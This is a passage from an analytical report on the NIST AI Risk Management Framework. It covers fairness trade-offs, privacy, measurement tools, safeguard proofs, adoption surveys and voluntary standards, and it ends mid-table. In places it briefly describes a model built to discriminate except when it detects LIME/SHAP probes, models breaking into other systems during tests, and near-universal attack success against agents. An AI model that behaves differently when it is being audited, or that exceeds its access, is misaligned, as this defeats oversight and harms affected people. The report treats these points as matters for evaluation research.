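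An operator can restrict what its own agent does and switch it off, but it cannot make other people's agents identify themselves or ban a dishonest agent from every site. When attackers published 1,184 malicious add-ons for OpenClaw agents, a careful operator could avoid installing them, but infected agents run by other people might still contact that operator's agent.

Ruan wants agent networks to have institutions like those of a human society, including courts, sanctions and shared norms. Ruan checked for them with a list of 64 yes-or-no criteria drawn from the work of the sociologist Talcott Parsons, and found that the OpenClaw network met at most 19 per cent. This result depends on the checklist as much as the scores for moral patiency do, and a software network may not need everything a human society does. The agents on Moltbook succeeded in only 6.7 per cent of the tasks they attempted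 together, so they were hardly a functioning society in early 2026. The lack of institutions will become a more pressing problem as agents become more capable.

### Labour, competition and election law

Defenders of the AI RMF can reply that these are matters for other laws. Someone who loses a job needs an income and perhaps retraining, whether the cause was AI, a robot or a cheaper import. Competition authorities can block mergers and punish firms that abuse a dominant position, whatever those firms sell. Election law can restrict deceptive campaigning regardless of the tool used. Legislatures wrote these laws to deal with the combined effects of many people's choices, and a standards agency has neither the authority nor the expertise to replace them.

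This argument is largely persuasive, and Kandasamy's own evidence supports it. Denmark and Sweden have some of the world's highest densities of industrial robots but the lowest inequality among rich countries. Kandasamy attributes this to stronger collective bargaining and to spending on help for jobseekers, which is 2.05 per cent of GDP in Denmark, 1.27 per cent in Sweden and 0.10 per cent in the United States. The countries differ in many other ways, but Denmark and Sweden did not keep inequality low by having each factory assess how its robots affected inequality nationally.

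But existing laws have gaps too. The US law on mass layoffs generally requires 60 days' notice only when an employer cuts at least 50 jobs at one site, so the 1,000 companies that cut 20 each would not have to warn anyone. Discrimination law protects people from unfair treatment on grounds such as race, sex or disability, so an applicant whom ten employers reject because a shared model gives unusual careers low scores may have no claim against any of them. Competition law may not help either if the employers bought the same product without any agreement among themselves.

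Legislatures can close such gaps, but they need information that the AI RMF could help provide. Under Govern 1.6 an organisation keeps an inventory of its AI systems, and under Manage 3.2 it monitors the ready-made models it builds on. If a law required employers to file those records with a labour regulator and to use a common name for each model, the regulator could count the employers relying on each one.

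## Whether the framework's characteristics can be measured and reconciled

A regulator could fairly easily count the employers that share a hiring model. Finding out whether the model is safe or fair is much harder. Yet the AI RMF's defenders and many of its critics assume that someone can do it well enough to guide decisions. If nobody can, a legal limit on unfairness is as hard to apply as a risk tolerance that a bank sets for itself.

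NIST's *Measure*, the online companion to the framework's Measure function, likewise bases trustworthy AI on reliable measurement. In the interview *AI Risk Management*, NIST's Elham Tabassi went further, saying "if you cannot measure it, you cannot improve it". That is a little too strong, since a bank can fix a broken appeals form without a metric. But to tell whether a new loan model is fairer than the old one, the bank needs some way to compare them.

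### The problems that NIST lists

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) names seven obstacles to measuring AI risk. The examples in the table are not NIST's.

| Obstacle | How it could affect a bank's loan model |
|---|---|
| Outside software and data | The vendor tested the model by its own standard and won't disclose it |
| Emergent risks | Applicants start using chatbots to write their applications, and nobody has a test for the effect |
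| Lack of agreed, reliable metrics | Two banks calculate fairness with different formulas |
| Stage of development | The model does well before launch but worsens as borrowers change |
| Real-world conditions | Busy loan officers rely on the score more than officers did in the trial |
| Inscrutability | Nobody can tell why the model gives an applicant a low score |
| Human baseline | The bank doesn't know how often its loan officers made the same mistakes |

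Some of these obstacles can be overcome with money and effort. A model that wrongly refuses 8 per cent of reliable borrowers is an improvement only if loan officers used to refuse a larger share. The bank could estimate the officers' rate by lending to a random sample of people they had turned down. If it lent $5,000 each to 200 of them and 40 per cent repaid nothing, it would lose $400,000.

The lack of agreed metrics is harder to overcome. NIST warns that people can game or oversimplify a metric, and that a metric may reflect the institution that developed it more than the harm. NIST also points out that a risk nobody can measure is not necessarily high or low, so an organisation should not count an unmeasured characteristic as a pass.

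### Two measures of fairness

Even perfect data would not settle whether a model is fair. A bank might use a model to warn it about applicants who are likely to default. Suppose 500 people will default in one group of 1,000 applicants, and 200 in another group of the same size. In both groups, the model catches 60 per cent of the defaulters, and 60 per cent of its warnings are correct.

| | First group | Second group |
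|---|---|---|
| People who will default | 500 | 200 |
| People who will repay | 500 | 800 |
| Defaulters the model flags | 300 | 120 |
| Total warnings | 500 | 200 |
| Reliable borrowers it wrongly flags | 200 | 80 |
| Share of reliable borrowers wrongly flagged | 40% | 10% |

In the first group, the 300 correct warnings are 60 per cent of the total, so the model issues 500 warnings, of which 200 are wrong. It therefore gives false warnings to 200 of the 500 reliable borrowers in that group, compared with 80 of the 800 in the second. The model treats the groups equally by two reasonable measures, but a reliable borrower in the first group is four times as likely to get a false warning.

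The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out the general relationship in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a study of tools like COMPAS, the sentencing software in the Loomis case. In words, it is:

share of reliable borrowers wrongly flagged = (defaulters ÷ reliable borrowers) × (wrong warnings ÷ correct warnings) × share of defaulters caught

The last two terms are two-thirds and 0.6 for both groups. The first term is 1 for the first group and 0.25 for the second, so multiplying the three terms gives 40 and 10 per cent respectively. An imperfect model that catches some defaulters cannot equalise all three measures when two groups default at different rates.

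A better model reduces the harm. If it caught 90 per cent of defaulters and 90 per cent of its warnings were correct, it would wrongly flag 10 per cent of reliable borrowers in the first group and 2.5 per cent in the second. The gap would shrink from 30 percentage points to 7.5, but the ratio would still be four to one.

The bank could instead require the model to wrongly flag 10 per cent of reliable borrowers in both groups. If the model still caught 300 defaulters in the first group, it could wrongly flag only 50 reliable borrowers there. Its warnings would then be correct 86 per cent of the time in the first group and 60 per cent in the second, so the same warning would imply a higher risk of default for an applicant in the first group. A model that could not catch 300 defaulters with so few false warnings would have to miss more defaulters in that group.

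The bank should also ask why the default rates differ. If it charged the first group higher interest, it may have caused some of the defaults. If its records are wrong, correcting them might bring the rates closer together. But where a real difference remains, the bank has to choose which measure matters more, and both choices are defensible. Passing either test also would not prove that the system was fair. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) gives the example of a system whose predictions are somewhat balanced between groups but which people with disabilities cannot use.

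### Privacy and accuracy

Some characteristics also conflict with each other. A model can memorise details of the people in its training data. Developers can limit this with differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single person's record changes the result much. But the noise also hides some of what the model is supposed to learn.

In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), Martín Abadi and colleagues measured how much accuracy models lost when trained to read handwritten digits with privacy protection. They set the strength of protection with a number called epsilon, which limits how much one person's record could change the probability of any result, leaving aside a very small allowance for failure. A smaller epsilon means more privacy.

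| Epsilon | Largest effect of one record | Accuracy | Mistakes per 10,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | No limit | 98.3% | 170 |
| 8 | About 3,000-fold | 97% | 300 |
| 2 | About 7-fold | 95% | 500 |
| 0.5 | About 1.6-fold | 90% | 1,000 |

The strongest protection increased the error rate almost sixfold. That might be acceptable for sorting post but not for reading the doses on prescriptions.

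The loss of accuracy can also be unfair. If noise typically shifts a count of defaulters by ten, it changes the estimated default rate by 0.1 percentage points in a group of 10,000 borrowers, and by 10 points in a group of 100. Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues similarly found in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) that accuracy fell most for groups poorly represented in the data. A bank that protects everyone's privacy equally could therefore make its worst predictions for minorities.

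Research can ease such conflicts. In 2022 Soham De and colleagues at DeepMind raised the best accuracy on a harder image test from 71.7 to 81.4 per cent without extra data or a weaker privacy guarantee (epsilon stayed at 8). Developers still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for privacy.

NIST describes conflicts between privacy and interpretability, and between accuracy and robustness. It says that analysis can show how large a trade-off is but does "not answer questions about how to navigate the tradeoff". Under the framework's *Manage* function, these trade-offs are part of the decision on whether to deploy a system.

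### Faulty measuring tools

An organisation that wants to measure fairness or explainability will probably use a method someone else has recommended. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a review for the World Privacy Forum, examined 18 AI governance tools, mostly from governments and international bodies. The tools ranged from questionnaires to software. Seven of them mentioned, recommended or used at least one of three measures that researchers had found problematic.

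One of the three is the four-fifths rule, which US agencies adopted in 1978 to screen for discrimination in hiring. Under the rule, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. A bank that approved 45 per cent of applicants from one neighbourhood and 60 per cent from another would fail, because the first rate is only 75 per cent of the second. But a bank that approved 96 and 99 per cent would pass, even though it refused applicants from one neighbourhood four times as often. The rule was a rough screen for American employers, and a tool that applies it to lending or medicine in another country may give false reassurance.

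The other two measures, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output by changing the inputs and observing how the output responds. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built a model that discriminated by race on real cases but not when it detected the artificial inputs these methods use. The explanations then attributed the model's decisions to harmless factors. Most developers would not cheat this way, but an auditor cannot rely on a method that fails against those who do.

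Kaye and Dixon also found the problematic measures in at least 12 items in a large catalogue of AI tools kept by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Their headline figure comes from a sample of only 18 tools, so a single tool moves the share by more than five percentage points. They also counted a tool that only mentions a measure the same as one that depends on it. The review shows that official endorsement does not guarantee a sound method, but it can't show how many organisations made bad decisions as a result.

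Better practice can correct these faults. Kaye and Dixon want publishers to document, test and review their tools, and to guard against conflicts of interest. They point to credit scores, which some countries have regulated since the 1970s and which evaluators check for accuracy and fitness for purpose. Most other automated scores have had no such scrutiny.

### The system in use

Even a good measurement of a model may not reliably predict what happens when people use it. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that risk management focuses too much on models and too little on the people, procedures and organisations around them. Even if each company reduces the hazards in its own component, the combined system may cause as much harm as before.

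For example, one loan model might catch 80 per cent of defaulters, while loan officers who distrust it check carefully and catch half of the defaulters it misses. Together they catch 90 per cent. A newer model catches 88 per cent on its own, but the officers trust it and catch only a tenth of the rest, so the total falls to 89.2 per cent. A test of the models alone would rank the new one higher.

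The essay's main analogy is Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people in 2005. The authorities later spent $14.5 billion on flood defences around New Orleans, but weakened public services and crumbling infrastructure, as well as broken levees, had contributed to the deaths. Similarly, a chatbot's developer may train it to refuse dangerous requests, but that training may become less effective over the very long conversations that some distressed users have. As with Replika, tests of single replies would miss this.

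The essay makes four recommendations:

- Policymakers should map the people, organisations and technology that contribute to a particular harm before choosing where to intervene.
- Organisations that deploy AI should assess the risks of their own uses, not risks to society as a whole.
- Developers and deployers should bring in outsiders with relevant expertise, including for decisions about which safeguards to use.
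- Governments and companies should pay for research and shared facilities for this kind of assessment.

This criticism applies more strongly to how organisations practise risk management than to NIST's text, since NIST calls AI systems socio-technical and warns that laboratory results may not match real use. The essay relies on cases and earlier scholarship and does not compare the two kinds of assessment experimentally.

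Assessing a system in use is also expensive and hard to repeat. A developer can run the same test on a model thousands of times, but a hospital can't repeat a year with different staff. If 500 hospitals use one model, each may need its own study, and many of those studies will be too small to detect a rare error. Developers still need to test the model before release, because waiting for evidence from use would be reckless where harms are irreversible. The two kinds of testing can detect different failures, so an organisation that can pay for only one should consider where its failures are likely to come from.

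### A proof about fixed safeguards

Security is another difficulty because attackers adapt to whatever an organisation has tested. In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof, which it said supports continually monitoring and updating AI safeguards (NIST, 2026). The proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), adapts the work of the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed that no consistent, fixed set of rules rich enough for arithmetic can prove every truth about arithmetic.

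Vassilev assumes that everything an AI system does is computation, and that an organisation has a policy on which prompts to block. A "checker" accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof it can verify. In the ideal version, prompts can be any length and computing power is unlimited. There are then infinitely many prompts to block, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless words.

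The proof concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. If the checker could verify even one such statement, someone could write a program that searched all prompts and proofs until the checker accepted a proof, then output the prompt it was about.

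This search program would be short. It has to contain the number *n*, but writing down a million takes only about 20 bits. If the rest of the program took 10,000 bits, a program of 10,020 bits would output a prompt that supposedly needs more than a million bits, which is a contradiction. So for large *n* the checker can never verify such a statement, even though infinitely many of them are true.

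Vassilev concludes that some harmful prompts will get past any policy, but this needs a further argument connecting the theorem's unprovable statement to the filter's decision. The statement that the checker cannot verify is about the length of programs, and a filter can block a prompt without verifying that statement. The theorem would apply even to a filter that blocked every prompt, which would be useless but would let no attack through.

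The version for real systems, which limit prompt length, has another weakness. In one of its two cases, the checker fails to verify the statement because the statement is false, as a good checker should.

The evidence Vassilev cites from attacks better supports the practical advice. Language is so ambiguous that a finite list of rules is unlikely to anticipate every way of disguising a request, and in one set of tests, attacks on AI agents nearly always succeeded. The proof does not show how to construct an attack, and Vassilev expects that adding rules against newly discovered attacks will make systems harder to attack.

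The theorem also doesn't show how often a safeguard will fail. A bank with a customer chatbot would want to know whether one attack in ten succeeds or one in ten million, and only testing can give it an estimate. That estimate will go out of date because attackers keep looking for new methods, so the bank should not rely for long on a single test done before launch.

### NIST's evaluation platform

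Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, argues that the ability to check AI systems is falling behind their capabilities. Taylor set up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST and now runs an AI company. Taylor notes that in summer 2026 an OpenAI system produced new mathematical results with proofs that others could check independently, while models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' systems during tests. No comparable proof exists that a model will behave safely. Taylor wants public, standardised testing tools to narrow the gap.

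On 24 July 2026, NIST (2026) published the plan for its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. Outside organisations can supply a dataset and a task, or submit a model. NIST runs the tests with common metrics and publishes the scores with their uncertainty.

Keeping test data hidden prevents remembered answers from inflating a model's score. If a model has seen 40 of the 100 questions in a public test and remembers the answers, and it gets half of the other 60 right, it will score 70 per cent. On new questions it would score about 50 per cent. Google DeepMind is working on the same problem. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to make tests of proprietary models more trustworthy.

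AITE launched with three tests and results from one model. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, all three tests involve analysing images, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST plans to expand to hundreds of tests in four phases, at a pace that depends on its capacity and how many organisations take part. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* caution against expecting similar results on new data and tasks.

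So far, the platform measures whether models are valid and reliable at particular tasks. Its first three tests do not cover privacy, explainability or fairness to loan applicants. A hospital could learn from a future test that one model reads scans better than another, but it would still have to find out how its own radiologists worked with the better model.

### Whether every characteristic is necessary

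Many people who call the framework insufficient still describe its seven characteristics as necessary, but NIST calls only validity and reliability a necessary condition of trustworthiness. It says that "rarely do all characteristics apply in every setting". It also writes that trustworthy AI depends on accountability, which comes close to calling accountability necessary too.

NIST's caution is sensible. Software that predicts metal fatigue in a bridge may use no personal data and make no decisions about individuals, so privacy and fairness hardly arise. But it has to be accurate, and someone has to be accountable if the bridge fails.

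Explainability is the most disputed characteristic. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, because experience had shown that it worked. The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that with medical AI, careful evidence of accuracy can likewise matter more than an explanation. If an opaque detector missed 2 per cent of tumours and an explainable one missed 5 per cent, choosing the explainable one would mean missing 300 more tumours in every 10,000.

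The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes that such a sacrifice is usually needed. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that for well-organised data, such as criminal or credit records, simple models that people can read directly are often as accurate as opaque ones. An organisation should therefore try a simple model before claiming that accuracy requires an opaque one. This advice is less helpful for images and language, where simple models do much worse.

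The need for an explanation also depends on what someone would do with it. A patient mainly wants the tumour found. A person refused a loan may want to correct a false debt in her file or argue that the bank misread her income, and an accuracy figure would not help her do either. Engineers also need explanations when conditions may change, because a model that has learned to recognise one hospital's scanner instead of tumours could pass every test in that hospital and fail in the next. An explanation must be accurate to serve any of these purposes, and the experiments with SHAP and LIME show that a plausible explanation can be inaccurate.

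### Better measurement and value judgements

Much of the difficulty with the seven characteristics is technical. Testing a model on hidden data can reveal memorised answers, and agreed formulas would let two hospitals compare their results. Trials with real staff can show whether a model helps them. Some quantities will stay uncertain, including the probability of catastrophes that have never happened, but measurement of ordinary systems could improve a lot.

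Other disagreements would remain even if measurement were perfect. The model in the fairness example wrongly flags 280 reliable borrowers across the two groups and misses 280 defaulters. The bank might be able to adjust the model so that it wrongly flagged only 140 reliable borrowers but missed 380 defaulters. If each missed defaulter costs the bank $10,000, the choice depends on how much weight the bank gives to the harm of a wrongful refusal.

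| Value placed on each wrongful refusal | Total cost, original setting | Total cost, new setting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $4.2 million | $4.5 million | Original |
| $10,000 | $5.6 million | $5.2 million | New |

The better choice changes at about $7,100. Researchers could find out what a refusal costs people in higher rent or a lost business. They could not show that a dollar lost by an applicant should count the same as a dollar lost by the bank, or how much an unjust refusal matters to someone who loses no money.

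Choosing a metric can also involve a value judgement. A bank makes one if it compares groups by approval rates when refusal rates would look much worse, even if its staff consider the choice a technical detail. NIST asks organisations to resolve trade-offs transparently and justifiably. For the bank, that should mean disclosing that reliable borrowers in one group are four times as likely to get a false warning, even though its warnings are equally accurate for both groups.

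## Whether using the framework changes what organisations do

People who make claims about the AI RMF's influence often don't distinguish between knowing the framework, producing its documents, making different decisions and causing less harm. A bank, for example, can measure its model carefully, record a large gap between groups, and launch the model anyway.

| What the framework might change | At a bank | What would show it |
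|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Staff take a course on the AI RMF | Answers to a survey or test |
| Documents | The bank writes the fairness record that Measure 2.11 calls for | The record itself |
| Decisions | The bank delays its loan model until it has narrowed the gap | A launch that would have gone ahead without the framework |
| Harm | The bank refuses fewer reliable borrowers | Wrongful refusals, compared with those at similar banks that don't use the framework |

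Suppose 1,000 banks train their staff on the framework. Half of them produce the documents, a fifth of those banks change a decision as a result, and half of those changes help applicants. Applicants would benefit at 50 banks, although a survey could show that all 1,000 knew the framework. A bank may also treat applicants better without having heard of NIST, because a regulator complained or a competitor had already done so.

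### Estimates of use, from 2 to 49 per cent

The lowest estimate comes from what companies publish about themselves. For the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), researchers used a language model to search the public documents of 2,972 companies worldwide, and invited the companies to correct and add to the results. Thirteen per cent of the companies said they aligned their AI strategy with a formal governance framework. Of those, 12 per cent named the AI RMF and 53 per cent named the EU AI Act. About 46 companies, or 1.6 per cent of the sample, therefore publicly cite NIST's framework, though others may use it without mentioning it.

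The same publication puts the share of companies that follow any framework at 28.7 per cent, which cannot be right because only one of its eleven sectors, communication services, is above that level, and most are below 15 per cent.

Surveys of people who work on AI governance produce much higher figures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a survey, run with the consultancy McKinsey, in which 33 per cent of organisations said the AI RMF had influenced their decisions on responsible AI. In Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* (2025), 30 per cent of respondents said development teams had received education on the AI RMF. The highest figure is from AuditBoard's *Benchmarking AI governance* (2025), in which 49 per cent of organisations were "aligning" with the framework.

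| Source | Sample | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO | 2,972 companies | Public statements of alignment with the AI RMF | 1.6% |
| Gradient Flow | 316 respondents, mostly at organisations with US operations | Team education on the AI RMF | 30% |
| Stanford HAI | About 500 organisations, none in China | Influence on responsible-AI decisions, as reported by the organisation | 33% |
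| AuditBoard | More than 400 risk, compliance and audit professionals | "Aligning" with the AI RMF | 49% |

These figures differ partly because the researchers asked different people. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) draws on roughly 500 respondents with direct responsibility for or expertise in AI governance, risk or investment. AuditBoard's respondents were in the United States, Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom (Hill, 2025, *Only a quarter of businesses have a fully implemented AI governance program*). A company without a risk department had little chance of taking part in either survey. AuditBoard sells compliance software, and a company that sponsors AI governance work paid for Gradient Flow's survey, so both companies had a commercial interest in the subject.

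"Aligning" is the vaguest of the measures, since it could describe a bank that has worked through all 72 outcomes or one that only mentions NIST in a policy. The surveys suggest that the framework is well known among specialists, especially in the United States, but that few companies worldwide publicly commit to it.

### Documents, decisions and incidents

AuditBoard's own figures suggest that alignment is often shallow. Only 25 per cent of respondents' organisations kept documentation of their models, which NIST asks for in Measure 2.9. So at least 24 per cent, or about half of those that said they were aligning with the framework, did not keep that documentation.

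Other surveys show a similar drop from general policies to daily practice. In Gradient Flow's survey, 75 per cent of organisations had an AI use policy, 54 per cent had a plan for responding to AI incidents, and 48 per cent monitored their AI systems in production. Some of the organisations that did no monitoring may have had nothing to monitor, since only 30 per cent had put generative AI into production. Gradient Flow gives the share of small companies that monitor their systems as 9 per cent in one place and 29 per cent in another, so neither figure is usable.

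Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found that 40 per cent of companies reported oversight of AI by their board or a committee, but only 12.4 per cent had a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems. Just 2.7 per cent reported a formal register of their AI models, which is similar to the inventory described in Govern 1.6. Companies may publicise board oversight but keep their registers private, so the real gap between the two is probably smaller.

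There is less evidence about decisions. The 33 per cent figure in the Stanford HAI report is the closest available, but it relies on organisations' own view of what influenced them and doesn't show that they stopped a launch or changed a system. Organisations are also under strong pressure to get products to market quickly. In Gradient Flow's survey, 45 per cent of all respondents, and 56 per cent of technical leaders, said that prioritising speed to market held back AI governance.

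Clear responsibility may help. On McKinsey's four-point scale of maturity in responsible AI, organisations that made a dedicated governance role or internal audit and ethics staff responsible for it averaged 2.6, compared with 1.8 for those where nobody was clearly responsible. This fits NIST's advice in Govern 2.3 to make executives responsible. But a well-run organisation is likely to assign responsibility and do everything else better too, so assigning it may not be what raised the score.

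In the McKinsey survey, 25 per cent of organisations said that their responsible-AI policies had reduced the number of AI incidents. The question was about such policies in general, not the AI RMF. But only 8 per cent of organisations reported any AI incident in either of the last two surveys, so many of those that claimed a reduction may have had few or no recorded incidents to reduce.

Public incident counts cannot supply the missing evidence. The AI Incident Database, a collection of reported cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a 55 per cent increase. If AI use had doubled over the same period, incidents per use would have fallen by 22 per cent. The editors also depend heavily on English-language news, so a wrongful refusal that no journalist heard about would not appear.

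### The simulated lender

Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, tried to find the point where work on the AI RMF stops having an effect. They used GPT-5.5, a language model from OpenAI, to simulate four employees of a consumer lender: a senior executive over the whole company, an executive over one line of business, a middle manager, and the person responsible for the AI system.

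Each simulated employee dealt with one of two systems. The first was a conventional model that scores the risk of a loan. The second was an assistant, built on a large language model, that helps underwriters, the staff who assess applications. Simons and Broniatowski also varied the problem:

- a borderline refusal with a weak justification
- an apparent disparity affecting a legally protected group, with no clear cause or person accountable
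- underwriters who had drifted from the intended way of working and relied too much on the system

The researchers tested all 24 combinations of four roles, two systems and three problems, running each five times for a total of 120 responses. Every prompt included the text of the AI RMF and asked the employee to address the problem, explain who had authority over it, connect the response to risk and identify its limits. A language model then scored the responses in a separate step.

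All 120 responses got full marks for understanding the role, turning the framework into suitable tasks and identifying who was responsible for what. Scores varied on "governance value", which is whether the work would help the organisation notice a problem, make a decision about it or correct it.

| Simulated role | Useful to another level of the organisation | Connected to someone with authority to act | Full governance value |
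|---|---|---|---|
| Senior executive | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Business-line executive | 23 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Middle manager | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| System owner | 4 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 |

Simons and Broniatowski's explanation is that different people hold the information and the authority to act on it, not that executives reason better. A system owner may be the first to see that underwriters have stopped checking the assistant's work, and can write a monitoring report, but cannot suspend the assistant. An executive can suspend it but may never see the report, or may see forty pages of technical detail with no decision to make at the end.

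The type of system mattered in another way. "Full fit" in the next table means that the system had a stable purpose, people used it as intended, and the lender could find and correct the risk within the boundary it managed.

| Result | Risk-scoring model | Underwriters' assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Full fit with the framework | 60 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
| Full governance value | 27 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
| Plausible reduction in risk | 17 of 60 | 5 of 60 |

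A risk manager can easily see what to check and adjust in a credit-scoring model. The model gives each applicant a score, the lender refuses applicants whose scores fall beyond a threshold, and later repayments show how accurate the scores were. If the model drifts, the lender can retrain it or move the threshold.

The assistant has no such threshold. It might mention a gap in employment in the first line of an application summary, leading the underwriter to read the rest with suspicion. Every fact in the summary could be true, and the underwriter would still formally make the decision. The problem would be how the underwriter relies on the summary, and a different workflow, more time for each file or closer supervision might fix it.

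Only 22 of the 120 responses described a plausible way of reducing risk, and all 22 had both full governance value and full fit. None of the 19 responses about the assistant that had governance value but lacked full fit described one. Full fit was not enough on its own, since 16 of the 20 responses about underwriters relying too much on the assistant had it, but none would plausibly have reduced the risk. Responses about the disparity between groups did best. Across the two systems, 12 of 40 would plausibly have reduced the risk, perhaps because lenders already have legal and compliance staff who know what to do about discrimination.

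These results describe a language model's answers, which another language model marked. Simons and Broniatowski observed no real bank, employee or applicant, and they present the study as a way of developing theory. Their statistical tests show that the model answers differently when told it is an executive, but do not measure how much real organisations differ.

The scoring also made some of the result likely in advance. To get full marks, a response had to connect the work to someone with the authority to act, which is easier for executives because they have that authority themselves. And because every simulated employee received the AI RMF, the study has no comparison with employees who lacked it, so it cannot show whether the framework helped, even within the simulation.

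It is useful because it gives researchers something specific to look for. They could take 50 problems that system owners at a real bank had reported and count how many reached someone who could act and how many led to a change.

### Advice from practitioners

Some people who have put such frameworks into practice describe similar failures. In *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks*, Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues (2025) draw on their work in human rights, security, online safety and related fields. They chose lessons by a "repetition test", keeping the advice they found themselves giving repeatedly.

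One common failure is to treat a risk assessment as a single event. If an assessment takes eight weeks and the developers release a new version every two weeks, the finished report describes a product four versions old, but colleagues may still treat it as authoritative. Allison-Hope and colleagues suggest keeping a list of priority risks up to date, reviewing the safeguards regularly, and maintaining a working complaints process that shows how risks are changing.

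Another failure is to keep risk staff away from the people designing the product, so that risk staff get involved after the important decisions and spend their time catching up. Consultation can also become separated from design, when a company holds formal meetings for a regulator while the product team learns about users separately. The paper recommends including specialists in the design process and counting the consultation that companies already do as evidence of compliance.

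Allison-Hope and colleagues also want companies to leave room for "getting to no". In many risk processes, people assume that the product will launch and look only for ways to make it acceptable. Manage 1.1 of the NIST framework allows for a decision not to proceed, but an organisation can complete that step without seriously considering that option. The number of projects it has stopped or substantially changed would be a fairly good sign of whether it takes the option seriously, although staff who know the process well may drop bad ideas before anyone records them.

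The paper is fairly positive about the AI RMF, which it describes as a credible setting for trying out new methods, but it criticises NIST for not referring to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under those principles, a company judges severity by how many people a harm affects, how grave it is and whether anyone can put it right. A bank following them would give more weight to a loan refusal that causes someone to lose a home than to one that delays the purchase of a car.

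The paper gives informed advice but has no data on organisations that followed it, and it describes its approach as "aspirational". Four of its five authors worked at Google when they contributed, and a large developer has an interest in flexible rules that build on what it already does.

### Chemical plants and environmental certificates

Other industries have used voluntary standards for much longer, and researchers have compared participants with non-participants. The best-known disappointing case is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade association started in the late 1980s, after the gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and dealing with local communities.

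*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government. It found no evidence that the programme had sped up improvement, and members were improving more slowly than non-members. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that membership raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme.

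Such findings can look very different with a comparison group. Suppose a trade association's members cut their emissions from 100 units to 80, while non-members cut theirs from 60 to 42. The association could truthfully advertise a 20 per cent reduction, but non-members would have achieved 30 per cent without joining.

Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found better results for ISO 14001, an international standard for managing a company's effects on the environment. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), they studied about 3,700 American facilities and found that certified ones complied better with government air-pollution rules. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), they found that certified facilities also reduced their emissions more than others. In both studies, they tried to adjust for the possibility that cleaner or better-run facilities were more likely to seek certification,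 but such adjustments cannot fully replace random assignment.

Outside audits are one plausible reason for the difference. A facility needed an independent auditor's approval to get and keep an ISO 14001 certificate. In the years King and Lenox studied, Responsible Care did not require outside certification and had no explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes. A company with a poor record could therefore join, benefit from the programme's reputation and change very little. The association later required members to be certified by an outside auditor.

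But the two programmes also differed in how participants joined. Companies had to accept Responsible Care to belong to the trade association, whereas a facility usually chose ISO 14001, often to satisfy a customer. The studies also covered different industries and used different measures. The contrast is consistent with audits having an effect, but doesn't isolate it.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat comes closer. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator, which already required factories to hire auditors. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), they randomly selected some factories for a new system, which assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked their work with repeat measurements. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit on particulates,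 when the true share was 59 per cent. Auditors under the new system reported far more honestly and the factories they inspected cut their pollution, which suggests that who chooses and pays the auditor can matter as much as whether a factory has one.

On this evidence, the AI RMF on its own looks more like early Responsible Care. NIST issues no certificate, so a company can say it is aligning with the framework without anyone checking. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, is closer to ISO 14001 because outside auditors can certify a company against it. In the McKinsey survey, 36 per cent of organisations said it had influenced their decisions.

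Even the comparison with ISO 14001 may be too hopeful, because that standard helped facilities obey pollution limits that the government had already set and could enforce, and many uses of AI have no such limits. Regulators can also measure a chimney's emissions in a standard unit, while an AI auditor may have only a faulty measure of fairness.

### A study that could settle the question

A convincing study would compare similar organisations that did and did not use the framework, and would measure harm without relying on the organisations' own paperwork. Lending is a good place to start, because there are many lenders and researchers can find out whether borrowers repaid.

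Researchers could recruit lenders that had not yet adopted the AI RMF and assign them at random to three groups for two years:

| Group | What it receives | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|---|
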